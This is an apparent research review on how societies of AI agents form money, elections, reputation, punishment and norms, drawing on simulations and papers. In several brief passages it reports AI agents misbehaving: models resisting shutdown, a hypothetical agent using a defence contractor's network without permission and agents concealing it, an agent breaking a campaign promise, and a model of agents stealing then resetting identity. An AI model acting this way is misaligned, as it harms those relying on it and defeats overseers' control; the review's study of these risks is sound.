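The coin has a misfit of zero in the forgetful village and 60 in the ledger village. In the forgetful village, minting the coin also benefits the minter, who gains 8 points a round from trade, or 96 in total.

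In the ledger village, using a coin is suboptimal but not maladaptive, because it is still far better than not trading. A group that mints a coin there makes a milder mistake than a group that keeps equal quotas in the damaged fishery.

The villagers shouldn't know which round is last. In the final round, nobody has a reason to accept a coin or protect a good record, and agents who foresee this might stop trading much earlier. The game master shouldn't enforce promises either, because Kocherlakota's argument assumes that nobody does. With full enforcement, neither coins nor a record would add anything. The record also works only if villagers keep the same identities, since a cheat with a new name would have a clean history.

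Researchers must also decide what counts as money. Kocherlakota compares the record to a balance sheet on which a villager's balance rises when they give and falls when they receive. Ferraciolli and Araújo (2025), in *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money*, point out that most simulations treat money as a medium of exchange, whereas some sociologists think it is essentially a way to measure value and record debts. By that definition, the record is already money. Researchers should therefore test only whether agents spend effort on a token that gives them no new information.

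### Simple programs that learned to use money

Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent put simple learning programs in Kiyotaki and Wright's economy in 1990. The programs were not trained on any text about money, and had to learn the storage costs and their own preferences from experience. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* rebuilds these experiments in code.

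There were 150 traders, 50 of each kind. Each kind started with 72 possible rules for trading, such as "if I hold cloth and my partner holds salt, trade", and 12 for consuming. Each rule's score started at zero and was then a running average of the rule's results. A trader followed the highest-scoring rule that applied. When a trader consumed something it wanted, the consumption rule passed some of its credit back to the trading rule that had made this possible.

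Salt became money. After 1,000 rounds of QuantEcon's version, traders like Ben held salt 53% of the time and fish 47%, close to the 50–50 split that theory predicts. In another experiment, every good had a higher storage cost, and 48 traders started with a token that was free to store but could not be consumed. By round 1,250, each kind of trader held a token between 22% and 37% of the time.

So agents that have never read about money can start using it when it helps them. If a language model agent also starts using money in a similar world, this is little evidence that it is copying a human template.

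The programs failed when they needed to speculate. When the value of each trader's preferred good was raised to 500 points, traders like Ada should in theory have held fish 29% of the time, but they never did. Their best-scoring rule for any good other than salt was to consume it, so they would have eaten the fish, which they didn't enjoy, before they could trade it. Marimon and colleagues blamed too little experimentation. The programs also reacted to immediate costs early on, and by the time they had learned more, no other traders were speculating.

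Human subjects often fail in the same way, according to Samanidou and colleagues. If language model agents refused the fish, researchers would not need to assume that the agents were following a script from human writing. If the agents accepted it, they might have worked out that fish was easier to trade or remembered a famous economics paper.

### Agents that knew about money but didn't make it

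In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Krishnan and Imas describe an experiment on the barter problem with language model agents. Each agent started with its own good, wanted a different one and could take one action per round. Barter worked in very small groups, but fewer than half of the trades succeeded with 8 to 12 agents. A central planner helped slightly.

The experimenters then let agents issue IOUs, which could have become money if agents had passed them on. The agents did not pass them on, even though they said in conversation that money would be a good idea. All trades succeeded once the experimenters built an exchange where agents could post bids and offers.

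This result is hard to explain whether agents respond to their situation or copy human templates. They had a reason to start passing on IOUs, because barter was failing, and they could describe the human template for doing so. Perhaps money did not appear because it takes several agents to start it. A single agent gains nothing by accepting an IOU that nobody else will take.

### What agents do when there is no work

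Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied which conditions make agents start trading, lending and bargaining. They ran worlds of six identical agents on GPT or DeepSeek models. The rules allowed agents to talk, vote, stand for office and transfer energy, but the prompts gave them no social or economic strategy.

One world had no productive work. Agents had energy balances and daily charges. Elected leaders chose a pack of resources for the public eight times, and picked the largest pack seven times. The agents sent 76 public messages and 7 private ones, but none transferred energy to another agent.

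The theory of money would predict this lack of transfers, since the agents had nothing to pay each other for. But Zhang and Shang ran this world only once. All six agents still had energy when they stopped, because they had reached a separate limit on calls to the model. Zhang and Shang point out that poverty therefore can't explain the lack of transfers. Because of that limit, a gift of energy would not have kept any agent going either, so the lack of work to pay for may not be the only reason that nobody gave.

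The other 24 worlds added work and lasted up to 25 days. Agents began with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day and 0.08 per model call, and stopped permanently if they reached zero. Each day there were three cybersecurity tasks, which earned 14, 22 and 34 units, but only if a program confirmed the solution.

In the main experiment, agents made 86 transfers in 10 of the 12 worlds. Thirty-four went to agents that could not otherwise have paid the next daily charge, and 30 of these recipients were still running after that charge. The transfers were small, totaling 135 units, about a seventh of the 944 units that agents earned by working. The average agent lasted only 11 days.

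### An office with power and an office without

Six of these 12 worlds had an elected "Allocator" who decided which agents got tasks. The other six had a "Figurehead", elected in the same way, but the program assigned tasks at random. If agents were only acting out an election, candidates should have made similar promises in both kinds of world.

Agents promised tasks ten times and traded votes for tasks three times in the Allocator worlds, but did neither in the Figurehead worlds. Candidates seem to have understood that a figurehead has no tasks to offer, which is good evidence that they responded to the office's powers and not just to its title.

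Real power also increased inequality. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for the number of tasks each agent received and one for its energy. A Gini coefficient is 0 under perfect equality and approaches 1 as inequality grows. The average was 0.085 higher with an Allocator. Nearly all of the difference came from energy, perhaps because leaders often gave tasks to themselves and could choose the valuable ones. But Allocators left a day's work unassigned less often, and the longest period that any agent went without a task was shorter. With only six worlds of each type, the effect on inequality just met the significance threshold that Zhang and Shang had set in advance (p = .025).

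Zhang and Shang could make this comparison because they counted a claimed relationship only if recorded events showed that it affected a later resource, obligation, decision or chance to work. A loan needed a message about a debt and a transfer in the opposite direction within a day. A promise had to name the candidate, the recipient, the task and the election. For a vote to count as traded for a task, the records had to show the conditional request, the vote, the victory and the assignment, in that order. Searching the text alone turned up 169 possible promises across all 24 worlds, but only 54 met the stricter rules.

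One candidate, A5, offered A4 a task and first choice of its category in return for support. A5 won, gave the tasks to three other agents and later admitted breaking the promise. A5 could have kept the promise, because an Allocator assigns the tasks. The same offer would have been meaningless in a Figurehead world, where the winner has no power to assign them.

### When energy stops mattering

Zhang and Shang then changed the Allocator world in three ways. They removed the instruction to survive, replaced political words with neutral symbols, or made energy purely symbolic, so agents could still see and transfer it but running out had no effect. Each row below covers four worlds, and the first row shows the matched, unchanged worlds.

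| World | Transfers | Rescues | Loans | Promises of tasks | Votes traded for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| No instruction to survive | 46 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral symbols | 47 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Symbolic energy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 5 |

Transfers almost disappeared when energy lost its use, but not when only the wording changed. This is the clearest case of agents giving up an economic habit that was no longer useful. The GPT worlds account for 39 of the 40 missing transfers, as DeepSeek agents had made hardly any to begin with.

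The loan results are less convincing. Loans fell from 12 to 1 after either change of wording, so their disappearance from the symbolic worlds may have little to do with energy. All 12 came from two GPT worlds, which may have been unusual. Promises also fell from 9 to 2 without the political words. Words like "leader" may have encouraged agents to behave like politicians, though the counts are small.

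In the symbolic worlds, agents also kept competing for work. They contested 89 elections and promised tasks 36 times, nearly always in the DeepSeek worlds. Zhang and Shang conclude that politics shifted from survival to controlling scarce work. But work now earned only a number that had no effect, so it is unclear why agents would want to control it. This is the experiment's best candidate for a borrowed form, since agents may have campaigned because people campaign in elections.

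There are other explanations. Developers train models to complete tasks, so the agents may have sought the work for its own sake. All the agents in these worlds also survived for 25 days, which gave them much more time to make promises. A version in which solving the tasks was pointless too, or in which the agents were told so in the prompt, would help separate these explanations.

### A town where the money stops

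None of these agents had to run an economy with prices and wages. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 menu items. Agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set prices and pay wages. The program accounted for every rupee, so Regmi and colleagues could see exactly where money went. In all 91 runs, the recorded total matched the agents' balances at every simulated hour.

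Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in runs with 12 times as many tourists as in runs with few, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each of these earned on average 3.07 times as much. The extra money then stopped circulating. Total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance, so wages were 20% of revenue with more tourists, compared with 90% with few. Owners changed about 0.3% of prices in either case.

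Giving money directly to agents did not help it circulate. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still had 96.7% of it 311 simulated hours later. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

The town had the form of a market but lacked one of its main functions, since prices and wages didn't respond to demand. It is harder to say that the agents borrowed this form, because the designers supplied the money, menus and jobs, and the agents could not have abolished the currency if they had found it useless.

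Neglect may explain the prices better than attachment to a market. Agents set prices about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding owners they can raise wages might restore the missing link, but they didn't test this. The agents who kept their grants may also have had little they wanted to buy.

The tourism and grant experiments also lasted only two simulated weeks, and a real café might well keep its menu and wages unchanged through two busy weeks. Only one run lasted 26 weeks, and it had no change in tourism and no grant, but it did show that two weeks can be misleading. The correlation between agents' starting and final wealth was 0.96 after two weeks, which makes the distribution look fixed, but 0.75 after 26 weeks.

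Two other results suggest that the agents learned little from the town. Removing their memory tools had no detectable effect on the economy, although there were only six matched pairs of runs. Replacing the Qwen model with gpt-oss-20b, however, changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured. Agents also kept inviting each other to talk, though about 97% of the Qwen agents' invitations failed. The error message usually stated clearly that they were already in too many conversations. The designers chose this limit, but agents who kept running into it might also keep using a currency that had stopped working.

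### Running the ledger test with language models

None of these experiments puts language model agents in the perfect-ledger world. Zhang and Shang's symbolic energy comes closest, but it is an easier test because a balance that does nothing is plainly useless. A coin in the ledger village still works as money, since each villager has a reason to accept it as long as the others do, even though the group would be better off without it.

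If the villagers inherit a coin, they don't have to spend points to mint it, and using it does them no harm. Groups should therefore start without a coin and decide whether to spend 60 points on one.

Krishnan and Imas's barter game would be a good starting point, because agents there already fail to trade without help. Researchers could let agents give goods away, add an action for minting coins, and show the full list of past gifts to half of the groups. The game would also have to run for many rounds, since nobody needs a good record in a game that ends after one trade. If agents in both halves fail to trade, as they did with IOUs, researchers will learn nothing about coins from the test. They should then explain the gift system to a few groups, to check that agents can use the record.

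## Which human institutions fail when agents can be copied, reset or run from the same weights?

The damaged fishery and the rotting village need invented physics because agents in an ordinary village face much the same problems as people. But agents already differ from people. Whoever runs an agent can start a second one with the same memories. A context reset can erase everything an agent learned in a session. Thousands of agents can run on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Humans developed elections, reputations, punishments and juries for people who each have one body, one memory and their own mind.

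Researchers can therefore keep the world the same and still test whether agents adapt their institutions. In one village, no agent can make copies, every agent keeps its memory, and the agents run on different models. In a second village, researchers remove one of these conditions. If an institution works in the first village but fails in the second, they can see whether the agents change it.

### One agent, one vote

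Suppose ten villagers vote on whether to split their food between two chests, with six in favour and four against. If one opponent makes three copies of itself before the vote, the proposal loses by seven votes to six, and the village keeps storing its food in a chest where it rots. Supporters could copy themselves too, but then the result would depend on who can run the most agents.

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) says that online voting among people requires each real person to have exactly one vote, with no way to buy more. Existing ways to check this rely on a person's body or social connections. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that neither method works for AI agents, which have no body and cost almost nothing to duplicate. It adds that no current standard guarantees that two AI voters are distinct.

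One partial remedy is to give newcomers very little weight. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a system for managing shared knowledge in which new identities start with a minimum weight and earn more through contributions that other members review. This limits the influence of each copy but not of all the copies together. If a newcomer's vote counted for a hundredth of an established member's, 1,001 newcomers would still outvote ten established members, and a program could easily create that many.

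Giving each agent one vote fails when one person can run many agents, as already happens on real platforms. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. With one vote per agent, the average owner would have had 88 votes.

Villagers could respond by counting owners instead of agents, or by banning new copies before a vote. Either response would suggest that they had noticed the problem. But refusing every copy a vote could also be a mistake, because a copy that has spent ten winters in the village has its own memories and its own food to lose. The villagers therefore first have to decide when a copy becomes a member.

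### Three ways to treat a copy

Gurney and Morstatter simulated three answers. They copied the skill of each of 16 route-planning agents once. Eight customers then posted 64 paid tasks, which competed for four slots of computing time.

| What the copy counts as | Who works and who gets paid | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | The copy owns its skill, does the task and keeps the payment | 40 |
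| Licensed capacity | A temporary worker with no account does the task, and the skill's owner gets paid | 24 |
| A successor | The original and the copy share a duty, and whichever does the task gets paid and frees the other from it | 40 |

The count of 24 leaves out 64 temporary workers, each of which disappeared after one task. Whether copies counted as suppliers or as licensed capacity made no difference to the agents' work, but it would matter in an election. If every participant had a vote, the planners and their copies would hold 16 of 24 votes when copies count as licensed capacity and 32 of 40 when they count as suppliers. The customers' share would fall from a third to a fifth.

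The simulation shows that these arrangements can run, but it doesn't show whether any works better than another. Every task succeeded, so the simulation couldn't show what happens when an original and its copy both neglect a shared duty. The original planners also started with no money, so it made no difference that successors didn't inherit any. The agents had no say in which arrangement they lived under.

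The successor arrangement is still worth looking for. Gurney and Morstatter searched areas such as licensing, service contracts and company succession, and found no complete human equivalent. Agents that invented it themselves would probably not be repeating a human template, at least until developers train models on their paper.

### A reputation that an agent can throw away

Reputation, like the record of gifts in the ledger village, works less well if a cheat can return under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) works out when reputation fails for an agent that wants to earn as much as possible.

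In the model, a better reputation brings an agent more business. The volume of business it handles, v, ranges from 0 to 1. Each round, the agent can either work honestly and earn a fee, or steal part of what customers have entrusted to it and start again under a new identity. In the baseline example, the fee is 6% of v and stealing yields 70% of v. A new identity costs 0.05 and starts with a volume of only 0.01.

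Suppose the agent values a payment in the next round at 90% of the same payment now. Suppose also that reputations change so slowly that v is practically fixed. The two choices are then worth:

- **Staying honest:** 0.06v in every round, which adds up to 0.06v ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.6v.
- **Cheating once:** 0.7v now, minus 0.05 for the new identity, plus 0.0054 for all the later fees on a volume of 0.01. The total is 0.7v − 0.0446.

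An agent gains by cheating when 0.1v exceeds 0.0446, which means a volume v above about 0.45. The agents that customers trust most therefore have the strongest incentive to cheat them. An agent with a volume of 0.2 does better by staying honest (0.12 against 0.095), but one with a volume of 1 does better by cheating (0.655 against 0.6).

Without a deposit, and with reputations this slow to change, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when:

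Share a thief can take > fee ÷ (1 − value today of one unit paid next round)

Here 0.7 is greater than 0.06 ÷ 0.1, or 0.6. If the agent valued the next round's payment at 95%, the right-hand side would be 1.2, and an agent with more business would have more reason to stay honest. Reputation can therefore still work when identities are disposable, if future business is valuable enough.

A deposit also helps. If customers could seize 10% of v from a cheat, cheating would be worth 0.6v − 0.0446, which is always less than 0.6v. This calculation ignores the cost of tying up the money. Gatta and colleagues include that cost and find that larger deposits lead honest agents to put less effort into their work.

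The model describes a patient profit-seeker, so it fits an owner who runs agents for money better than it fits the agents. An agent that expects a reset after the current job, and cares only about that job, would compare 0.7v with 0.06v. Reputation would give it no reason to be honest, although its training might.

### Punishing an agent that forgets

Many human communities punish repeat offenders more severely. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) analyses this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If an institution records each player's offences and raises penalties as they accumulate, cooperation can become the better choice.

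Fines that rise with each offence work only if both the enforcer and the offender remember the earlier offences. Suppose a villager can steal three units of food a day, and the fine starts at two units and rises by two with each theft. The first theft gains the villager one unit and the second loses one, so a villager who remembers the first fine and understands the pattern will stop. A villager whose memory resets every night will think each theft is its first. After five days it will have stolen 15 units and paid 30, and it will be ready to steal again on the sixth.

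Doubling the fines, as a human institution might, would teach this villager nothing, because a reset makes it impossible to learn from punishment. Showing the villager its record every morning would work better. So would publishing a fine of four units for any theft, because the villager could read about the penalty without having experienced it. That threat can work if the agent expects to be around to pay, but it won't deter an agent that will shut down before the fine is due.

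Punishment can fail even when agents have a record of it. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt Emergence World, agents could read that they had been punished, but the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one game hour. Anchor, the agent whose role description called for physical confrontations, received 54 of the 57 punishments in one study and kept committing crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that a punishment may have no effect if it leaves the agent's prompt unchanged. They recommend technical controls that block the act, which in the village would mean locking the chest.

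*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests that courts may also have trouble deterring AI agents. Fines and prison deter people who value money and freedom, and AI agents don't value either by default. Developers could try to change that, but an agent that wanted its own money might put its interests ahead of its owner's, and one that wanted freedom might resist being switched off.

It is also unclear whom to punish when an agent has copies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine twins called Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are satisfied as long as one of them prospers, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will deter them.

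Punishing a single copy of an agent would be a weak deterrent if the agent treats the survival of other copies as partly its own. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 that suggest some models do this. Several models resisted shutdown more when they read that no other copy of them existed. But the experiments were about shutdown, and a fine might affect agents differently.

### Juries of copies

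If each juror is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of eleven 75.3%. If all eleven are copies that always give the same answer, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single juror.

Agents with the same weights don't always agree, since they may have different memories and models usually choose their words partly at random. On the other hand, different weights don't guarantee independent mistakes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared stock predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which come from three different companies. The correlation between their errors was 0.96. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent voters:

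3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03

The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model. It would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models had made independent mistakes.

Stock prices may be an extreme case, because the models may share a general optimism about the market. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a larger panel on 1,000 items in which the judges had to decide how two statements were related. Any judges will tend to fail on the same hard questions, but even after adjusting for difficulty, the paper found that the nine judges were worth only about two independent ones.

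Copies can still be useful as witnesses. If five copies each look into a different chest and find it empty, the village has five observations, but it has only one if all five read the same villager's report about one chest. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that the reports alone may not be enough to tell these cases apart, because separate observations can produce identical reports and a single observation can be reported in several wordings. The village would have to record where each report came from.

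Human jurors hear the same evidence but think about it differently. Jurors copied from one agent would think much alike, so they might do better to split up and gather different evidence. Agents that made this change would keep the jury's purpose while reversing the rule that all jurors hear the same evidence.

### A company run by agents

Some human institutions may work for agents if they are modified. Arbel and colleagues propose adapting the corporation, which keeps its name, property and debts even when all of its employees have been replaced.

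In one hypothetical case, a home assistant starts 17 copies of itself to speed up someone's internet connection. Agents from other companies join in, and one of them uses a defence contractor's network without permission. When the police arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and none of the others admits to using the network.

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of identifying AI agents into two parts. "Thin" identity means knowing which person is behind an AI's action. "Thick" identity means sorting agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can punish or reward the unit that acted. They argue that punishing owners alone isn't enough, because even careful owners can't predict or supervise everything their agents do.

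Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Its human owners would have to disclose their ownership, but AI agents would run it. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. The agent in charge could give other agents limited permission to act for the company.

The certificate establishes thin identity by linking every action to an owner. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on self-interest. Agents need money and computing power to get whatever they want, so the agent in charge should share control only with agents that have the same goals. Companies that share control with agents that have other goals will lose their resources and close. The survivors should act like single agents that want to avoid fines.

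An A-corp would help most with reputation and punishment. Customers could judge the company, which outlasts its agents, and a court could seize the company's assets after the guilty copy was gone. A town could give votes to the companies' owners instead of to the agents. An A-corp wouldn't help with juries, because working for the same company doesn't make agents' mistakes more independent.

Arbel and colleagues did not run an experiment, and their argument depends on agents protecting their resources. Anchor's long record of punishments is a reason to doubt that agents would do this, although Anchor was not running a company. Owners could also abandon a disgraced A-corp and register another. Disclosing ownership would make this harder to hide, but only if customers checked it.

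Gurney and Morstatter accept that their search for new institutions may keep leading back to familiar ones, which would suggest that these work for reasons more basic than human limitations. An agent society that keeps a human institution may therefore still have adapted. If agents start companies when their members come and go, but rarely when the same members stay, they are probably responding to their situation.

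### A church about memory loss

Crustafarianism, the religion on Moltbook, looks like a human institution that agents adapted for themselves. Like a church, it has five tenets, three rituals, 32 verses and an oath for its prophets, according to the magazine New Humanist. But it is mainly about memory. In its origin story, agents once lived in "one brittle shell", meaning the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. When the shell cracked, "identity scattered". Then a Claw taught the agents to molt, shedding what was out of date and keeping what was true.

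Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) add in *Agents in the Wild* that the religion's hope of an afterlife depends on backups of the file that stores an agent's personality. People take eternal life on faith, but backing up a file is sensible advice for an agent. If believers backed up their files more often than other agents and lost less as a result, the religion would have a useful function, but none of these studies measured that.

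It is also doubtful that agents created the religion. Most agents on Moltbook ran on a schedule that woke them every few hours, so Li treats irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. The account that first posted about Crustafarianism posted irregularly. Moltbook then shut down for 44 hours after a security breach, and every agent needed new login details. Afterwards, the share of posts about Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% to 0.18%. Li concludes that the religion depended on people to keep going.

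Each piece of this evidence has weaknesses. An agent could post irregularly for technical reasons, and interest in a joke about lobsters might well fade within two weeks without any shutdown. Li also gives conflicting accounts of the restart. In one passage the human-prompted agents return first, but in another the scheduled agents resume before people get involved again. Still, the breach revealed that people could post directly as any agent, so a post's appearance on Moltbook doesn't reliably show that a model wrote it.

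The religion was also small. Zhang and colleagues counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers in its main community, on a network with more than 137,000 posts. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that a single agent wrote most of the posts promoting the religion, and few other agents passed them on. The number of believers is uncertain because about one in seven agents on the network showed signs of sharing an owner with others.

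*Let There Be Claws* (2026) leaves open whether the religious language came from prompts, coordination among agents or both. Someone adapted a church to the problems of an agent with limited memory, but it may have been a person making a joke. Researchers could run a cleaner test without human operators by giving some groups of agents lasting memories and resetting others. If doctrines about memory appeared mainly in the groups that were reset, they would be a response to the agents' situation.

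### Notes for agents that would never meet

Human prompting is less of a concern in a case from mid-2026, when thousands of AI agents left notes for each other on a small public wiki. Each agent ran for an hour or two while taking a timed test and kept no memory afterward. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate or built the wiki for them, but they wrote down questions and answers that could help others taking the same test.

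*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed 1,201 usernames that had edited the test pages. Each arriving agent chose where to write, what to call itself and how to word its note. For each choice, its chance of picking an option was close to that option's share of what it could see. For example, if a fifth of the latest edits were on one page, about a fifth of the agents choosing a page picked it.

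The usernames contained 4,128 pieces, such as "Agent", "Helper" and "Scout", but only 256 different ones. De Marzo and colleagues simulated newcomers that built their names from three pieces each. For each piece, a newcomer had a 93% chance of copying one from the last 30 names and a 7% chance of inventing a new one. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, and the most common appeared 477 times, compared with 256 and 432 on the wiki. They had chosen the 7% rate to match these two wiki figures, so the better evidence for the model is that it also reproduced how often pieces appeared, from the most common to the rarest.

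Agents' priors showed most clearly in their wording. Some agents called the fourth round of the test "R4" and others called it "#4". Agents that saw only "#4" on a page still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and agents that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. On average, agents departed from what they saw about three times as often for habits like capitalisation as for terms invented on the wiki.

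The agents never built an index. When they left, the wiki had 3,769 pages but only 1,022 links between them, and 88% of the pages had no links pointing to them. A newcomer could find a page only by looking through the latest edits or guessing its name. An index would have helped the agents, and they must have known about indexes from their training text, so they could have made one either by copying a human template or by responding to the situation.

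De Marzo and colleagues note that the agents had no incentive to build institutions. But the agents did write notes, which also mostly helped others, so selfishness doesn't fully explain the lack of institutions. Perhaps no agent ran long enough to notice how much was getting lost. Researchers could test this by repeating the setup with some agents that run for days.

The wiki suggests a third explanation for what agent societies do. Agents may work out what they need or repeat their training text, but they may also simply copy whatever is in front of them. People copy too, but they tend to copy those who seem successful. Pages on the wiki attracted writers because they had been edited recently, and once a few agents had used a page, additional users made little difference. Copying of this kind would not weed out bad habits. However, De Marzo and colleagues could see what was on display but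 not what each agent read.

In the rotting village, newcomers that copied like this would fill whichever chest they saw others filling, even if it was empty every winter. Researchers could detect this by starting some villages with one chest in use and others with two, then replacing the villagers every few years. If each village keeps the arrangement it started with, the agents are following local habit rather than a general preference for a single store. Researchers should also count each village as one observation, however many agents live in it, because the first few arrivals may have determined what everyone else does.

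## What conventions arise among learning agents that have no human language?

Nearly all the agents described so far run on models trained on text about human societies. Researchers can also train agents without any text, like the simple traders that learned to use salt as money. The modern version of this method is multi-agent reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts by acting mostly at random and earns points, called rewards, for certain results. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent is usually a neural network that takes in an image of its surroundings and picks a simple action, such as a step to the left. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same world at once, so the best action for each keeps changing as the others learn.

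These agents can't repeat what books say about markets or taboos. If they start to trade, it is because trading earned them more reward than the other things they tried. Their behaviour in an unfamiliar world can therefore serve as a baseline for language model agents in the same world.

### Barter and local prices

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) studied trade in a game called Fruit Market, where ten agents walk around a grid of apple and banana trees. Half are Apple Farmers, which always succeed in picking apples but have only a 5% chance per step of picking bananas. They earn 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. The other half are Banana Farmers, for which these numbers are reversed. An agent can offer one to three of one fruit for one to three of the other, and the program swaps the fruit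 when two nearby agents make compatible offers.

After each had trained for 800 million steps, the agents mostly picked the fruit they were good at picking and traded it for the fruit they preferred. When both kinds of tree were equally common, they traded one apple for one banana. When apple trees were twice as common, they traded three apples for two bananas. The rules did not require these exchange rates, since both sides would have gained from trading at any of the available ones.

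Johanson and colleagues then split the map into an apple-rich region, a mixed region and a banana-rich region. The table shows roughly how many bananas agents traded for an apple in each.

| Barrier between regions | Apple-rich | Mixed | Banana-rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thin walls that agents could trade across | 0.67 | 1 (very few trades) | 1.5 |
| Thick walls | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |

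When the mixed region had thin walls and only a quarter of its usual trees, about half of its agents became merchants. They bought fruit on one side and sold it at a higher price on the other. Apple Farmers that did this earned 22% more than those that didn't, and Banana Farmers earned 32% more. Unlike the villagers in Project Sid, these agents had not learned about the job from text. They discovered it because other agents' trading had created a difference in prices.

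Trade depended on the game's design and the learning algorithm. The game takes away a point for every step an agent spends starving. Without this penalty, agents mostly picked the fruit they wanted to eat, ate it at once and had nothing left to trade. When agents could drop fruit or give it away but couldn't make offers, they almost immediately stopped doing either. A gift earns nothing unless the other agent gives something back, which it hasn't yet learned to do. With an older learning algorithm, trade did not develop, and half of the agents never did better than an agent that stands still and starves.

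An institution may still be useful in the learning agents' world even if they fail to develop it. Johanson and colleagues believe that people would learn to trade by dropping or giving fruit.

No fruit became money either, but Apple Farmers and Banana Farmers didn't need money because each always wants what the other has. In *History Matters* (2026), two learning agents took turns deciding whether to accept a small loss to give the other a large benefit. They never helped each other until the designers let them transfer money. After 5,000 training episodes, each agent paid the other one unit for help and always received help in return. Money was useful here, but the designers had given each agent a balance, so the agents only had to learn to spend it.

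### Taboos that protect nobody

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied rules that have no direct benefit. Eight agents collect berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, later berries are worth only 1 point to that agent. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one did the harm.

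Agents could also punish each other with a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. When an agent broke the taboo, the others saw it change colour, and whoever punished it received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Other populations had this taboo and a second one against a harmless berry. A third set of populations had no taboos.

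Populations without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. Those with two taboos avoided it better than those with one. By late in training, they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into punishing the innocent, but none with two did. However, the populations with two taboos had a higher total reward only in the middle of training, partly because punishing someone for eating a harmless berry loses the group points and protects nobody.

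*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) attributes the benefit of a second taboo to practice. Agents have to learn to spot an offender and aim the beam, and the second taboo gives them more chances to practice both.

This complicates the search for human templates in agent societies, because a pointless ritual that looks copied from training text might help the group indirectly. Researchers could repeal the ritual in half of the runs and check whether the agents still enforce their useful rules equally well. Language model agents probably benefit less from practice at enforcement, since they already know how to fine someone. But *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) offers another explanation that could apply to them. Members can see whether their group punishes those who break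 a silly rule, and so judge whether it will enforce the important rules. In the paper's mathematical model, groups with more silly rules do better if these rules are no burden.

In Köster's experiment, the designers chose which berries were taboo, marked the agents that ate them and rewarded other agents for punishing the offenders. The experiment therefore shows how agents learn to uphold rules, but it doesn't show where rules come from.

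### A tax planner that learns

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) applied the method to government. Their agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses to earn more coins. A separate learning agent, the planner, sets income tax rates and tries to balance equality against productivity.

The agents and the planner that sets the tax are hard to train together because the best choice for each depends on what the other does. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the agents therefore learn under random taxes first, and the planner starts learning alongside them afterwards.

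In a one-step economy, where economists can calculate the best tax from a formula, the planner's tax matched it within statistical noise. This makes it more believable that learning agents can find good arrangements where no formula exists. In the more complex economy, the planner did better than the standard tax policies that Zheng and colleagues compared it with.

The planner could choose the tax rates but could not replace the tax. The environment also came with coins and a central market that matched buyers with sellers. Johanson and colleagues point out that all the working agents shared one neural network, so whatever one agent learned about trading, the others knew at once. Sharing a network speeds up training, but it also makes a convention much easier to establish.

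### Why separately trained groups clash

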